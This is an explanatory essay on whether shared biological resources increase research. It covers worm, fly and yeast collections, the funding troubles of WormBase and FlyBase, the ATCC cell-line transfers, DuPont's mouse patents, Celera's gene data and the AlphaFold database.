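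To do such an experiment, a researcher needs the gene's sequence to make RNA that matches it. The worm genome project had put its map online before the sequence was complete. The stock centre could supply mutants lacking the gene, which were useful for comparison because a worm with the gene silenced should look much the same. Because the effect was so puzzling, researchers also needed to know what others had seen, including results that made no sense yet, and they shared these by telephone and at meetings. Ambros and colleagues list groups in fifteen cities, from Bristol to Vancouver, whose work contributed to the discovery, and say that it could not have happened without the community and its resources.

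Fire and Mello co-wrote that account. Scientists seldom play down their own part in work that won them a Nobel Prize, so the exchange was probably as important as they say. But the account doesn't specify each city's contribution, so readers can't tell whether the discovery needed all fifteen groups or only two or three.

Other researchers built on the discovery of RNA interference. By 2000 they had used it to silence genes systematically along one worm chromosome, which was possible because the genome project had identified the genes there. By 2004 others were running large screens of the same kind in fly and human cells. The first drug based on RNA interference won US approval in 2018. Counts of papers don't show how each piece of shared work here made the next one possible.

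### Did the services come before the growth?

Ambros and colleagues go further and write that worm studies "would not be possible without" the stock centre, WormBase and WormAtlas. This can't be literally true. In 1977, before the stock centre opened, Sulston and Horvitz published the lineage of the cells that form after hatching. Ellis and Horvitz published their cell-death screen in 1986, and the first microRNA (a very short RNA that regulates other genes) was reported in 1993. The paper that made green fluorescent protein a standard marker in living cells followed a year later. All of this work contributed to Nobel Prizes and predates both WormAtlas and WormBase. The RNA interference paper came out in the year WormAtlas began and two years before WormBase had its name. ACeDB and the stock centre may well have helped with the later of these discoveries, and all three services have helped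 with work since then.

The centre opened sixteen years after Brenner's proposal and four years after the newsletter. As with the government-funded stock centres described earlier, people wanted it because the field was already growing and needed a better way to collect and distribute strains. The centre received fifteen requests in a year, which suggests that laboratories were still mostly sending worms directly to one another, or that few laboratories worked on them yet.

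So the centre did not start the growth of worm research. Brenner's mutants and map are better candidates, along with the people his project attracted, several of whom later produced the reference works. It is much harder to tell whether the centre sped up growth already under way. If worm researchers needed the 1.4 to 5 years of apprenticeship that Bettencourt and colleagues estimated for other fields, those drawn in by Brenner's 1974 paper would have started publishing between about 1975 and 1979, and those drawn in by the centre between about 1980 and 1984. But Sulston and his colleagues finished the cell lineage in the early 1980s, which could also have drawn people in, so dates alone can't separate the two effects.

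Ambros and colleagues include a graph showing a steep rise in C. elegans papers over the decades. They don't compare it with papers on other animals or with biology as a whole, so the graph can't show that the worm's shared resources caused the rise.

The authors also have a stake in the answer. Six of the eleven are Nobel laureates, and the other five run or work for the three services. The article thanks the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for the grants that pay for all three. The University of Minnesota, which hosts the stock centre, says in its news item *An elegans solution* (2025) that the article makes a case for continued funding. This gives little reason to doubt the figures for strains and requests, which a stock centre has to keep anyway, but the claims about what would have happened without the services deserve more caution.

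### Who pays for the services

NIH pays for most of them. It also requires the Genetics Center to recover part of its costs, so each user pays $30 a year plus $10 per strain, or $150 per strain for companies. If all 30,000 strains went out at the academic price, they would bring in about $300,000 a year, not including the annual fees. Databases have no such obvious product to sell, because people look up a gene without ordering anything.

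Funding for the databases was shrinking well before 2025. According to BioEd Online's *Funding for model organism databases in trouble*, the genome institute at NIH was spending $17.6 million a year on five organism databases in 2016 and told researchers that it planned to cut its support by 30 to 40 per cent. That same year, several databases formed the Alliance of Genome Resources to share software and a common website. Sternberg and colleagues wrote in 2024 that WormBase had less than half its 2010 funding, even before adjusting for inflation, and could not maintain its level of service alone. Its main NIH award fell from $2.2 million (NIH's *WormBase*, 2020) to $1.44 million (NIH's *WormBase*, 2024). NIH's *Alliance Central* (2024) lists $5.2 million for the joint project, so some of the support had probably moved to the Alliance.

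One good reason to merge is that seven groups do much of the same work by each maintaining their own website and search tools. Another is that a biologist who wants to compare a gene in worms, flies and fish has to learn several systems. But Sternberg and colleagues acknowledge that one community may wait longer for the changes it wants if the software is shared.

WormBase stopped producing new releases in late 2025 because of the long decline in funding and the planned merger, not the sudden grant cancellations that hit the fly database that year. It announced the decision "with heavy hearts" and said that its curators would keep reading papers and enter the results at the Alliance, though some of this work might slow down. The old website remains available as an archive. Some of its contents are out of date, but it still holds kinds of data that the Alliance cannot yet display.

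### The FlyBase dispute

More than 4,000 laboratories have used FlyBase, the fruit fly counterpart to WormBase. NIH had supported it since 1992 through a grant to Harvard University that also paid for teams at Indiana University, the University of Cambridge and the University of New Mexico. In May 2025 the US government cancelled more than $2 billion of federal funding to Harvard, including the FlyBase grant, which was worth over $2 million a year.

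Harvard covered the salaries for a few months and then gave notice to all eight of its FlyBase employees, about a third of the team, as The Transmitter's *Harvard University lays off fly database team* reported that August. FlyBase (2025) warned that it had enough money to keep the website online for only about another year and asked fly researchers for donations. Private donors, the Wellcome Trust and fly laboratories contributed. By the autumn the American side had raised about $150,000, which, with the money raised in England, was enough to support the remaining staff for a year, according to The Transmitter's *Fly database secures funding for another year, but future remains in flux*. In September a federal judge ruled that the cancellation of Harvard's funding was unconstitutional, but FlyBase did not immediately get its grant back.

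FlyBase had regained part of its NIH funding by March 2026. NIH restored the money for the American teams but not for the curators in Cambridge, who add most of the new findings. FlyBase now asks laboratories for $250 a year for each fly researcher, and says the database will no longer be updated without these contributions. Replacing the entire old grant at that rate would take payments for 8,000 researchers, though the Cambridge team needs only part of that money. Voluntary payments did not work when the Bloomington stock centre tried them.

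### Did research suffer?

People with years of specialist knowledge lost their jobs, and scientists spent months raising money. For *Sustainability during instability*, Imker (2025) interviewed the people behind nine long-running biological databases, including WormAtlas, and found that reduced support and fiercer competition for grants were already diverting their energy. They expected database closures to do worse harm, such as making data harder to use and causing a permanent loss of expertise. These are forecasts by people who run databases, and Imker did not measure research output.

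Fly and worm research has not visibly shrunk so far. FlyBase (2026) published a new release on 18 June 2026, and both stock centres kept operating. Any damage would take time to appear, because a database that stops adding papers is only slightly out of date after six months but much less useful after five years. It would also affect other services, such as Virtual Fly Brain, an online atlas of the fly's nervous system. Its *FlyBase Funding* (2026) explains that the atlas gets its gene and stock records from FlyBase, so new data would stop arriving by that route if FlyBase stopped updating.

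The FlyBase cut could in principle provide the comparison that the worm's history lacks. The government withdrew the money because of a quarrel with Harvard, not because of the state of fly research, so one could compare the later output of fly laboratories with that of laboratories working on zebrafish or mice. But cuts to other grants in the same period would make any difference harder to attribute to the loss of FlyBase's funding. And if fly research held up, that may be because donors kept FlyBase running.

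## What did yeast researchers gain from a complete set of mutants?

The fly and worm stock centres filled up gradually, mostly with mutants that laboratories had made for their own projects. Between 1998 and 2002, yeast researchers instead removed almost every gene in baker's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, one gene per strain, and let anyone order the whole set. Yeast genetics was already a large field, so the collection did not start its growth, but it is a useful test of what researchers gain when a shared resource is complete.

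### The community before the collection

Yeast genetics had a slow start. Øjvind Winge in Copenhagen and Carl Lindegren in Illinois were breeding yeast in the 1940s, but Fincham (1994), reviewing *The Early Days of Yeast Genetics*, suggests that the organism posed too many puzzles too early. Winge often found several genes for the same function, while other geneticists were trying to match each gene to one enzyme. The work became easier in the 1950s. Robert Mortimer made the first large set of mutants that needed extra nutrients. He and his student Fred Sherman also used an enzyme from snail stomachs to soften the sacs around yeast spores so they could separate the spores.

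A summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, then brought in people from other fields. It began in 1970 and takes 16 students for three weeks, according to Robert Wood Johnson Medical School. Gerald Fink and Sherman ran it for many years, and Fincham credits it with attracting a good number of very accomplished molecular biologists to yeast. At that size, fewer than 300 people would have taken it by 1988, so its influence must have come from the caliber of its students and the people they taught.

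Botstein and Fink (1988), in *Yeast*, attributed the organism's success to the ease of experiments and to its researchers' tradition of cooperation. They were praising their own community, but the history of the standard laboratory strain, S288C, partly supports their claim. *Historical Evolution of Laboratory Strains of Saccharomyces cerevisiae* attributes its wide use partly to the generosity of Mortimer and other researchers, including Botstein and Fink. The strain was also practical because researchers could get it in both mating types, the yeast equivalent of sexes, with otherwise identical genes.

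### Removing every gene

When an international network of laboratories finished sequencing the yeast genome in 1996, about half of its roughly 6,000 genes had no known function. The usual way to find a gene's function is to remove it and see what goes wrong. Until then, each researcher had made mutants as needed, and according to Botstein and Fink (2011), in *Yeast*, the field came to see this as "rate limiting". Some laboratories had tried to speed up the work by inserting DNA into the genome at random. One project made more than 11,000 mutants this way but hit only about 2,000 genes, because random insertions hit some genes repeatedly and miss others.

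*The Yeast Deletion Collection* (Giaever and Nislow, 2014) recounts that the complete collection was too expensive for a single grant. NIH limited grants to $500,000 a year, so Mark Johnston and Ronald Davis divided the project. Over three years, Johnston received $1.26 million to build the strains, and Davis received $1.05 million for the more than 50,000 short pieces of DNA needed to build them. Together the grants came to about $770,000 a year.

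Sixteen laboratories in North America and Europe shared the work of making the mutants. They took the genes in order along each chromosome, in sets of 96, the number of wells in a standard laboratory plate. Kelly, Lamb and Kelly (2001) note in *Genome-Wide Generation of Yeast Gene Deletion Strains* that the laboratories did not try to skip genes that other researchers had already deleted or understood. This duplicated some work but let users compare mutants made by the same method in the same strain.

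To delete a gene, a laboratory made a piece of DNA that contained an antibiotic-resistance gene and had ends matching the DNA on either side of the target. Yeast readily swaps matching DNA into its chromosomes, so in some cells the resistance gene replaced the target's entire coding sequence. The antibiotic killed the cells in which no swap had occurred, and the laboratory checked that the survivors had the new DNA in the right place.

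The inserted DNA also carried two barcodes, each a sequence of 20 DNA letters that identified the strain. With four possible letters at each position, there are 4²⁰, or about a trillion, possible barcodes. The consortium had planned one barcode per strain but added a second early in the project because errors in making the DNA could spoil a barcode.

Yeast can live with either one or two sets of chromosomes. The consortium usually started with a two-set cell and removed one copy of a gene. From this cell it bred single-set strains of both mating types that lacked the gene, then mated these to produce a two-set strain with no copy of it. The collection has a little over 21,000 strains, rather than the 24,000 that four versions of 6,000 genes would make, because 18.7 per cent of the genes were essential. Yeast died without these genes, so each has only the version that keeps one copy.

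### Testing every strain in one flask

Barcodes let a researcher grow thousands of mutants together and still measure each one. Suppose someone wants to know which genes help yeast to tolerate a drug. They mix about 5,000 strains in equal amounts, divide the mixture between two flasks and add the drug to one. Both flasks grow until a typical strain has doubled ten times. The researcher then extracts the DNA, copies all the barcodes and counts them with a sequencing machine. These invented counts come from samples with the same total number of barcodes:

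| Deleted gene | Before growth | After growth, no drug | After growth, with drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| B | 200 | 200 | 25 |
| C | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 200 | 200 | 400 |

A count gives the strain's share of the flask, so a strain that stays at 200 has kept pace with the typical strain. The effect of the drug, measured in doublings, is

log₂(count with drug ÷ count without drug)

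For strain B this is log₂(25 ÷ 200) = −3. It doubled seven times with the drug and ten times without it, so gene B probably helps yeast tolerate the drug. Strain C's result is 0 because its count fell just as far without the drug. It grows slowly either way, but would look sensitive if one compared only the counts before and after treatment. Strain D doubled once more with the drug than without it, which suggests that losing gene D makes yeast more resistant.

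Small differences are harder to interpret. A count of 200 varies by about 14 through chance, and the difference between two such counts varies by about 20. If the researcher listed every strain whose count fell by 40 or more, over 100 of the 5,000 would be listed by chance even if the drug did nothing. Researchers therefore repeat the screen and test the interesting strains individually.

The same 5,000 strains would fill 53 plates for each condition if they had no barcodes. A laboratory without the collection would first have to make the strains, which had taken 16 laboratories several years.

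Strains that keep one copy of a gene help researchers find the targets of drugs. Many drugs act on proteins that yeast can't live without, so strains that lack the genes for those proteins don't survive. A strain with one copy usually makes less of the protein and is more sensitive to a drug that blocks it. Researchers used this sensitivity to identify the target of cladosporin, a compound that shows promise against malaria.

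### What a complete set revealed

With a complete set of mutants, researchers no longer have to guess which genes are worth testing. An early screen found 268 genes that affect yeast's response to a toxin made by other yeast. Researchers had previously connected only 15 of them with the toxin. Yet 226 already had names, so researchers had studied most of these genes without thinking to test them against the toxin.

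The full set of mutants also let researchers test a common assumption among biologists, that if a cell makes more copies of a gene's instructions under stress, it probably needs that gene to survive the stress. In its 2002 report, the consortium compared genes' activity under stress with their importance for survival across the genome and found little correlation. A researcher who tested only a few well-chosen genes could easily have missed this.

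The collection also made large studies of double mutants practical. Yeast can often survive the loss of one gene because another compensates. If removing both is fatal, the two genes probably have related functions. In *Systematic genetic analysis with ordered arrays of yeast deletion mutants* (2001), researchers crossed a strain with one mutation to about 4,700 deletion strains and looked for combinations that died. A laboratory needed to supply only the first mutant. *High throughput mutagenesis and screening for yeast engineering* reports that later work extended the method to 23 million double-mutant strains.

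Other groups built libraries on the same plan. In one, each strain has a different protein fused to a fluorescent marker that shows where the protein is in the cell. *From beer to breadboards* (2024) also describes a library designed to let researchers quickly make new variants of the whole set. The deletion project also inspired mutant collections in the bacterium *E. coli* and in thale cress.

### How widely researchers used it

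By 2014 researchers had carried out more than 1,000 genome-wide screens with the collection. In *Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome*, Turco, Chang and colleagues (2023) found 531 studies by 366 research groups up to May 2022. If each study belongs to one group, at least 201 groups published only one of them. The collection therefore reached many laboratories that did not specialise in such screens, though the count doesn't show how many were new to yeast.

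The same survey counts 14,495 screens, but this overstates the number of separate experiments, because about 6,100 of the screens each record one gene's activity across some 1,500 mutants, mostly under a single condition. Researchers also order individual strains for smaller projects. For example, *Comprehensive Mutational Landscape of Yeast Mutator Strains* (2025) used 97 strains from the collection to study patterns of mutation that also occur in human cancers.

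It is harder to say how much the collection sped up discovery. Botstein and Fink report that the share of yeast genes with at least a roughly known role rose from about 30 per cent in 1996 to about 85 per cent in 2011. But Dolinski and Botstein (2005), in *Changing perspectives in yeast research nearly a decade after the genome sequence*, had already counted 4,299 such genes out of 5,773 (74 per cent) only three years after the collection was complete. They found that most new functions still came from papers about a few genes at a time, and that different genome-wide methods agreed surprisingly little. Some of the papers on a few genes may have used strains from the collection, so its contribution is uncertain.

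The return may have been slow partly because researchers shared the strains much better than the results. Chuartzman and Schuldiner (2018), in *Database for High Throughput Screening Hits (dHITS)*, point out that papers often discussed a few genes and left the rest in supplementary tables that were hard to search. In 2014 Giaever and Nislow doubted that a central store of results would help much, because screens varied so widely. Turco and colleagues built one anyway, with help from 150 yeast researchers, and found that mutants unable to make the amino acid tryptophan were sensitive to more than 1,000 compounds. If a drug screen picks out such a mutant, researchers now have reason to suspect that the drug is disturbing the cell's tryptophan supply.

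### Errors that every user inherited

A faulty mutant made in one laboratory usually misleads only that laboratory and its readers, but faults in a shared collection affect everyone who uses it. Published collections of features for AI models can spread faults in the same way. The Petes laboratory found that 96 yeast strains from a single plate had an extra mutation in *MSH3*, a gene involved in repairing DNA. Because the consortium had filled its plates in chromosome order, the 96 deleted genes were neighbours. A screen for DNA-repair genes could have wrongly implicated that whole stretch of chromosome, and a second laboratory using the same strains would have got the same wrong result.

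Some mutants had other hidden changes. One early study found that 8 per cent of the single-set mutants it examined had abnormal numbers of chromosomes or chromosome parts. If losing a gene slows growth, a cell with a second mutation that restores growth can also take over the culture. Turco and colleagues compared strains with and without second mutations and estimated that the second mutations raise the relative risk of assigning a gene the wrong function by at most 3 per cent. This is reassuring for large analyses, but less so for conclusions that depend on one strain.

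The consortium had a partial remedy from the beginning. To make each two-set strain that lacked both copies of a gene, it mated two single-set strains, which it had usually produced separately. If one parent had a harmful extra mutation, the other's normal copy would often mask it. The consortium recommended these two-set strains, but researchers used them in fewer than 5 per cent of genome-wide screens. Giaever and Nislow attributed this to habit, easier follow-up work with single-set strains and the popularity of the double-mutant method.

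Many researchers remake the deletions behind their most important results. *Systematic Identification of Determinants for Single-Strand Annealing-Mediated Deletion Formation in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* remade deletions of several genes and confirmed its findings. The collection's curators at Stanford collected users' complaints on a website and released a supplement of about 300 corrected and additional strains.

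Screens can give different results even when the strains are correct. Turco and colleagues compared pairs of screens that tested nearly the same thing. On one measure, 68 per cent of pairs from the same laboratory gave similar results, compared with 39 per cent of pairs from different laboratories. Likely reasons include differences in the version of the collection, the growing conditions and how laboratories measured growth.

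Some problems came from the parent strain. The consortium used S288C because the genome project had sequenced it, even though it forms spores poorly. The versions used for the collection also lack several genes for making nutrients, which can affect growth even in rich medium. Comparing a mutant with its parent doesn't reveal this effect, because both lack the same genes. Two groups have since made versions of the collection that can make these nutrients.

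Another group deleted the same genes in a different laboratory strain, Sigma 1278b, and found that some were essential in only one of the two strains. One possible explanation is that some deletions are fatal only in combination with a variant elsewhere in the genome, similar to the effect seen in double mutants. The consortium's figure of 18.7 per cent essential genes therefore applies to S288C growing in rich food, and the list of essential genes would be somewhat different for other strains or conditions.

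## Does access to shared biological materials cause more research?

Stock centres mostly hold strains that people already want. For example, the strains that Horvitz's laboratory chose for the worm centre would probably have led to more research than the rest even without the centre. A centre's materials can therefore be heavily used even if the centre caused none of the research on them.

In *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants*, Furman and Stern (2006) separate two reasons why researchers might use a repository's materials heavily. The selection effect is that important materials tend to end up in repositories. The marginal effect is the extra research that happens because a repository holds a particular material. To measure the marginal effect, Furman and Stern needed materials that had reached a repository for reasons other than their popularity.

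### Separating the two effects

Biologists who create a new strain or cell line (a population of cells that laboratories can keep growing) usually publish a paper describing it. Later researchers who use it usually cite that paper, so citations give a rough count of use. Suppose a repository takes over a set of cell lines, and we compare the papers that first described them with similar papers from the same journals. These figures are invented:

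| | Citations a year before the transfer | Citations a year after |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on the transferred cell lines | 8 | 9 |
| Comparison papers | 4 | 3 |

After the transfer, the cell-line papers get three times as many citations as the others. But they already got twice as many beforehand, which is the selection effect. Comparing the cell-line papers only with their own past is misleading too, because most papers lose citations as they age. The comparison papers lost a quarter of theirs. If the cell-line papers had done the same, they would have fallen from 8 to 6. They got 9 instead, so the estimated marginal effect is 50 per cent:

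(9 ÷ 8) ÷ (3 ÷ 4) = 1.5

This is also difference-in-differences, but with proportions instead of the absolute numbers in the earlier two-species example. It assumes that both groups would have lost the same share of their citations without the transfer. But important papers may lose citations more slowly than ordinary ones. If the cell-line papers would have lost only a tenth of their citations, they would have fallen to 7.2, and the estimated effect would drop to 25 per cent. Researchers can partly check the assumption by looking at whether the two groups' citations were already changing at different rates before the transfer.

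### Three collections that changed hands

Furman and Stern studied the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC), a non-profit repository in Virginia with the world's largest collection of cells and microbes. In the early 1980s it took over the Tumor Immunology Bank from the Salk Institute and the Human Tumor Bank from Sloan-Kettering, because both institutions were short of money. In 1994 it began adding the collection of Adi Gazdar, who was leaving the US National Cancer Institute for a university in Texas. ATCC staff told Furman and Stern that the moves were unrelated to rising demand for the cells. Each collection also moved as a whole, so nobody picked out the popular cell lines.

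Scientists could already get these cells before the transfers, because the previous owners exchanged them with colleagues. The study therefore compares asking a colleague for cells with ordering them from a catalogue, a comparison that the history of the worm centre lacks.

The two economists found 108 papers that first described materials in the three collections. They matched each one with the article printed just before it in the same journal and, where they could, with the journal's most similar article from that year. They counted citations up to 2001. Because news of a transfer spread early and some cells took two years to become available, the economists treated the three years around each transfer separately.

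Papers tied to the collections already received about twice as many citations as the comparison papers before the transfers, and their citations rose further afterwards. Furman and Stern's main estimate, which allows for each paper's usual citation rate, is a rise of 135 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 77 to 211 per cent). They summarise their main results as a rise of between just over 50 and more than 125 per cent. The rise was smallest for the Gazdar collection, at 55 per cent, but that figure comes from only six papers and a shorter period.

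The effect also grew with time, from about 20 per cent soon after a transfer to more than 100 per cent ten years later. Furman and Stern think this is because a repository keeps materials that individual laboratories would lose or discard. Their best example is a bacterium that Thomas Brock found in Yellowstone's hot springs in the late 1960s. It had no obvious use, but ATCC kept it. More than fifteen years later, a company used the bacterium from ATCC's collection to make the polymerase chain reaction practical, and the reaction became the standard way to copy DNA.

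However, slower ageing could produce the same pattern. When Furman and Stern let the papers in the collections follow their own trend, the estimated jump fell from 135 to 46 per cent, and its 95 per cent interval included zero. When they measured the trends before and after the transfer separately, citations to these papers grew by an estimated 6 per cent a year relative to the comparison papers before the transfer, and by 3.7 per cent a year after it. The earlier estimate is so imprecise that the true trend may have been flat, but growth may also have been under way already. Furman and Stern also noticed a slight rise two to three years before the transfer period and advised some caution as a result.

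In the June 2010 manuscript of the article, which the *American Economic Review* published in 2011, the estimated rise ranges from 57 to 135 per cent. When the analysis allowed for a separate trend, the rise was 68 per cent and statistically significant. Another analysis left out the comparison papers and relied on the cell-line papers being different ages when the transfers happened. It gave a similar result, so the effect does not seem to come from a poor choice of comparison papers. A rise of a half to two-thirds is easier to defend than the larger figures, and is still a lot for a change in who distributes the cells.

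### Price and trust

A repository can make materials cheaper to obtain and more trustworthy. In 2006 Furman and Stern tested whether cost mattered by comparing ATCC's prices, which averaged about $233. For a cell line that cost $40 more than the average for its collection, citations after the transfer were about 14 per cent lower in the Tumor Immunology Bank and 28 per cent lower in the Human Tumor Bank. The 14 per cent estimate could easily be due to chance. ATCC also did not set its prices at random, and if it charged more for cells that were difficult to grow, the difficulty could have put people off as much as the price. The text of the 2010 manuscript no longer discusses this test.

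Researchers need a source of cells they can trust because different cell lines can look alike. In the 1970s Walter Nelson-Rees and his colleagues showed that HeLa, a vigorous line of cervical cancer cells, had overrun dozens of widely used cell lines. Between 1998 and 2000, scientists still published more than 300 articles using a line called KB, which had come from a mouth cancer but had become contaminated with HeLa cells. ATCC checks the identity of the materials it accepts, which few laboratories have the time or equipment to do.

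If this checking attracts users, it should help most where people have less reason to trust the original source. In the 2006 paper, citations rose more for authors outside the United States, but the difference was clear only in the Human Tumor Bank. American laboratories may also have found it harder to get cells from abroad. The 2010 manuscript has better evidence. Citations rose 70 per cent for papers from top journals and more for papers from other journals, though the difference was only marginally significant. The standing of the author's university made no clear difference. The evidence for trust is therefore suggestive, and neither version shows how much of the total effect comes from trust rather than easier ordering.

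Furman and Stern also found that the number of institutions citing a paper for the first time rose by 98 per cent after the transfer. Citations from articles that spanned several subjects rose by more than 150 per cent, while those from single-subject articles fell slightly. This suggests that the repository helped people outside the original owners' circle, who would have found it hardest to ask for the cells as a favour.

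They then estimated the cost of a citation. Depositing a material costs at most about $10,000. A typical paper from a top-ten biology department gets 24.6 citations in its first five years, and a 68 per cent rise would add 16.7 more, at about $600 each. They estimated that research grants cost at least $2,887 per citation. This is a good argument for spending a little more on repositories, but not for spending much less on research, because repositories can only distribute materials that someone has already made.

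### Mice under DuPont's patents

A second test comes from special strains of mice, which geneticists depend on much as fly workers depend on stocks. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled access to some of these strains because it held patent rights over two methods of engineering mice. One produces Oncomice, which have an added gene that makes them prone to cancer. The other produces Cre-lox mice, which let researchers switch a gene on or off in one kind of tissue. Even academics needed costly licences, had to report to DuPont every year and could owe it royalties on later discoveries.

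These rules also affected scientists who wanted to give their mice away. In 1994, Klaus Rajewsky of the University of Cologne created a mouse that let researchers turn on a mutation in one type of cell at a chosen time. He never considered patenting it, but according to The Scientist's *Ongoing battle over transgenic mice*, he had to fill in a DuPont form whenever a colleague asked for the mouse, and it spread more slowly than he had expected.

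NIH negotiated agreements with DuPont over Cre-lox mice in July 1998 and oncomice in 1999. The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) explains that academics could then get either kind from the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit mouse supplier, for a small fee and a one-page form. Nothing changed for knock-out mice, in which researchers have disabled a gene. These were also patented, but the patent's owner had never enforced it against academics.

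In *Of Mice and Academics* (2016), Murray, Aghion and colleagues used this difference to estimate the effect of access. They followed citations to 2,171 papers, each describing a new research mouse. The agreements affected 28 papers on Cre-lox mice and 102 on oncomice. The comparison group was 1,895 papers on knock-out mice and 146 on mice with spontaneous mutations. In an earlier draft, Murray and colleagues say that mouse geneticists had not expected the timing or scope of the agreements, so few could have planned their work around them.

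Aghion presented the following estimates in his lecture slides, *Économie de la science* (2016). The "last author" of a biology paper is usually the head of the laboratory.

| Citations to the affected papers | Change after the agreements |
|---|---|
| All citations | +30% |
| From last authors who had not cited the paper before | +38% |
| From last authors who had cited it before | +14% (not significant) |
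| With keywords new to that mouse | +26% |
| With keywords already linked to that mouse | −8% (not significant) |
| In journals that had not cited the paper before | +38% |
| In journals that had cited it before | +20% |

Most of the increase came from authors and institutions that had not worked with the mouse before. The keywords suggest that these new users also brought new questions. Use of the old keywords did not increase, as it should have if the agreements had only let existing users work faster.

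The differences between the two kinds of mice also fit this explanation. Before the agreements, the Jackson Laboratory could distribute oncomice but not Cre-lox mice, so the agreements improved access to Cre-lox mice more. Citations rose by 47 per cent for Cre-lox mice and 27 per cent for oncomice. Cre-lox mice gained citations mainly in basic research journals, while oncomice gained them in applied journals, where DuPont's licence terms had been the main obstacle. The Cre-lox figure depends on just 28 papers, so a few unusually successful mice could have strongly affected it.

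Murray and colleagues also checked for earlier trends, and the result was more reassuring than in the study of cell lines. Before the agreements, citations to the affected papers had been growing only 0.3 per cent a year faster than citations to the others. After the agreements, citations to the affected papers jumped by about 15 per cent and then grew by an extra 5 per cent a year. At that rate, the total gain would reach about 46 per cent after five years. A gradual rise makes sense because laboratories need time to obtain mice, breed them, run experiments and publish.

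Murray and colleagues found no fall in the creation of new engineered mice after the agreements, despite the common argument for strong patents that people will create fewer tools if others can use them cheaply. This is good evidence that academics who made mice did not need DuPont's restrictions as an incentive. It is much weaker evidence about companies that invent the methods. DuPont had already developed Cre-lox by then, and it could still charge commercial users because the agreements applied only to non-profit research.

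### Genes that Celera sequenced first

If open access increases research, restricting access should reduce it. The economist Heidi Williams tested this in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), using human genes that the company Celera had sequenced before the publicly funded Human Genome Project did. Celera sold access to its data and required companies to pay for commercial use. It lost control of a gene when the public project sequenced it and put the result online. The project had done this for all of these genes by 2003.

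Williams estimated that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development on the affected genes by 20 to 30 per cent. Celera's genes might have been less interesting to begin with, so she also followed individual genes as they became public. The restrictions lasted only about two years, but the gap in research persisted after they ended.

Later work makes it harder to blame patents in general. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), Bhaven Sampat and Williams compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found that patents had no important average effect on later research. One possible reason is that a patent must disclose the gene's sequence, whereas Celera restricted access to the sequence itself. The mice fit this explanation too. Both knock-out and Cre-lox mice were patented, but only the owner of the Cre-lox patent stopped academics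 from getting the animals. The effect on research seems to depend on whether researchers can obtain the material in practice.

### From more citations to a growing field

Citations can rise without an increase in research. ATCC lists a paper beside each material in its catalogue, so people who order the material know which paper to cite, and may cite it instead of another paper about the same work. Furman and Stern tested for this by looking at closely related papers by the same authors. If researchers had only switched from one paper to another, the related papers should have lost citations, but they gained them. This counts against switching between an author's papers, though the catalogue could still have made the authors better known and so brought more citations to everything they wrote.

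Researchers may also have switched from other scientists' materials, which is harder to detect. *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation* (2010), by the same five economists, reports that other articles cited each Cre-lox mouse paper about 14 times a year and each knock-out mouse paper about 22 times. That makes roughly 390 citations a year for all the Cre-lox papers and nearly 42,000 for all the knock-out papers. A 47 per cent rise in Cre-lox citations is about 180 a year. If all of those came from laboratories that would otherwise have used knock-out mice, knock-out citations would fall by less than half a per cent, which is too little to notice. So the study shows that more people used Cre-lox mice, but it can't show that mouse genetics as a whole grew.

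The "new" authors are not necessarily new to the field. A geneticist with thirty years' experience of knock-out mice counts as new the first time she cites a paper on a particular Cre-lox mouse. To find out whether the agreements brought people into mouse genetics, someone would have to check the new authors' earlier work.

Tumour biology and mouse genetics were also large fields long before these changes. Researchers already had the training, equipment and questions to use a new cell line or mouse as soon as they could get it. In a field with few researchers, better access might increase research much less, because few people would know how to use the material. It might also increase research much more, if those researchers had no substitute for the material.

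Difference-in-differences may hide the start of a field's growth. The method subtracts any change in the comparison group, assuming that the event being studied did not affect that group. But if a shared collection drew many new people into a field, they would soon start using and citing other materials, including those in the comparison group. The calculation would then subtract part of the growth that the collection had caused. Comparisons of research on open and closed AI models would have the same problem if people learned their methods on open models and later used them on closed ones.

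## Do shared instruments, data and software have the same effect?

Methods, programs and data files might spread faster than living materials and reach more people, because they cost almost nothing to copy, while someone has to grow and post a cell line or a mouse. Ambros and colleagues describe an early example, green fluorescent protein, which comes from a jellyfish. Martin Chalfie was studying the worm's nerve cells when he heard about it, and he realised that if worms could make the protein, he could see which cells used a particular gene in a living, transparent animal. He started sending it to other biologists before he published the method in 1994, and they found that it worked in various organisms.

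The protein clearly became a standard tool after Chalfie's paper. About 100 papers in PubMed, an index of biomedical research, had used the phrase "fluorescent protein" before that paper came out, and more than 54,800 had by September 2025. The general growth of science can't explain this 500-fold rise, because even a literature that doubled every six years, as arXiv did, would have grown only about 36-fold since 1994.

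Ambros and colleagues, who include Chalfie, call the figure an "indirect measure". Rising use doesn't show that biologists did more research, since many authors might have studied the same cells with an older marker. The phrase also now covers more than 1,000 proteins, including a red one from coral. We also can't tell how much Chalfie's early sharing mattered, since others could have copied the method once he published it.

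### A prediction for almost every protein

Hill and Stein (2026) had a much better comparison in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, which studied a newer shared resource, the AlphaFold database. Proteins are chains of smaller molecules called amino acids. The chains fold into shapes that largely determine what the proteins do. Finding one shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more. AlphaFold2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. In a blind test in 2020, it averaged nearly 90 points out of 100, about as accurate as an experiment, up from nearly 60 for the first version two years earlier.

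Hill and Stein recount in an earlier draft that Google DeepMind published AlphaFold2 and about 365,000 predicted protein structures in July 2021. A year later, the company's free database held more than 200 million. DeepMind had trained AlphaFold2 on another shared resource, the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that experimenters have been adding to since the 1970s.

The release of the database is a better test than the opening of a stock centre. Few biologists expected predictions this accurate, so they could hardly have planned their work around them in advance. There is also little selection effect, because the database covers almost every protein.

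### More papers on unsolved proteins

The economists Hill and Stein followed 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024. Experimenters had already solved the structures of about 8 per cent of them, or of nearly identical proteins, so AlphaFold's predictions added little for that group. For the rest, the predictions gave the first detailed picture of the structure. Hill and Stein counted the papers about each protein, leaving out those that mainly reported a structure, and used difference-in-differences to compare the two groups. Like Furman and Stern, they compared proportional changes, because the solved proteins had been getting 9 to 18 times as many papers as the others.

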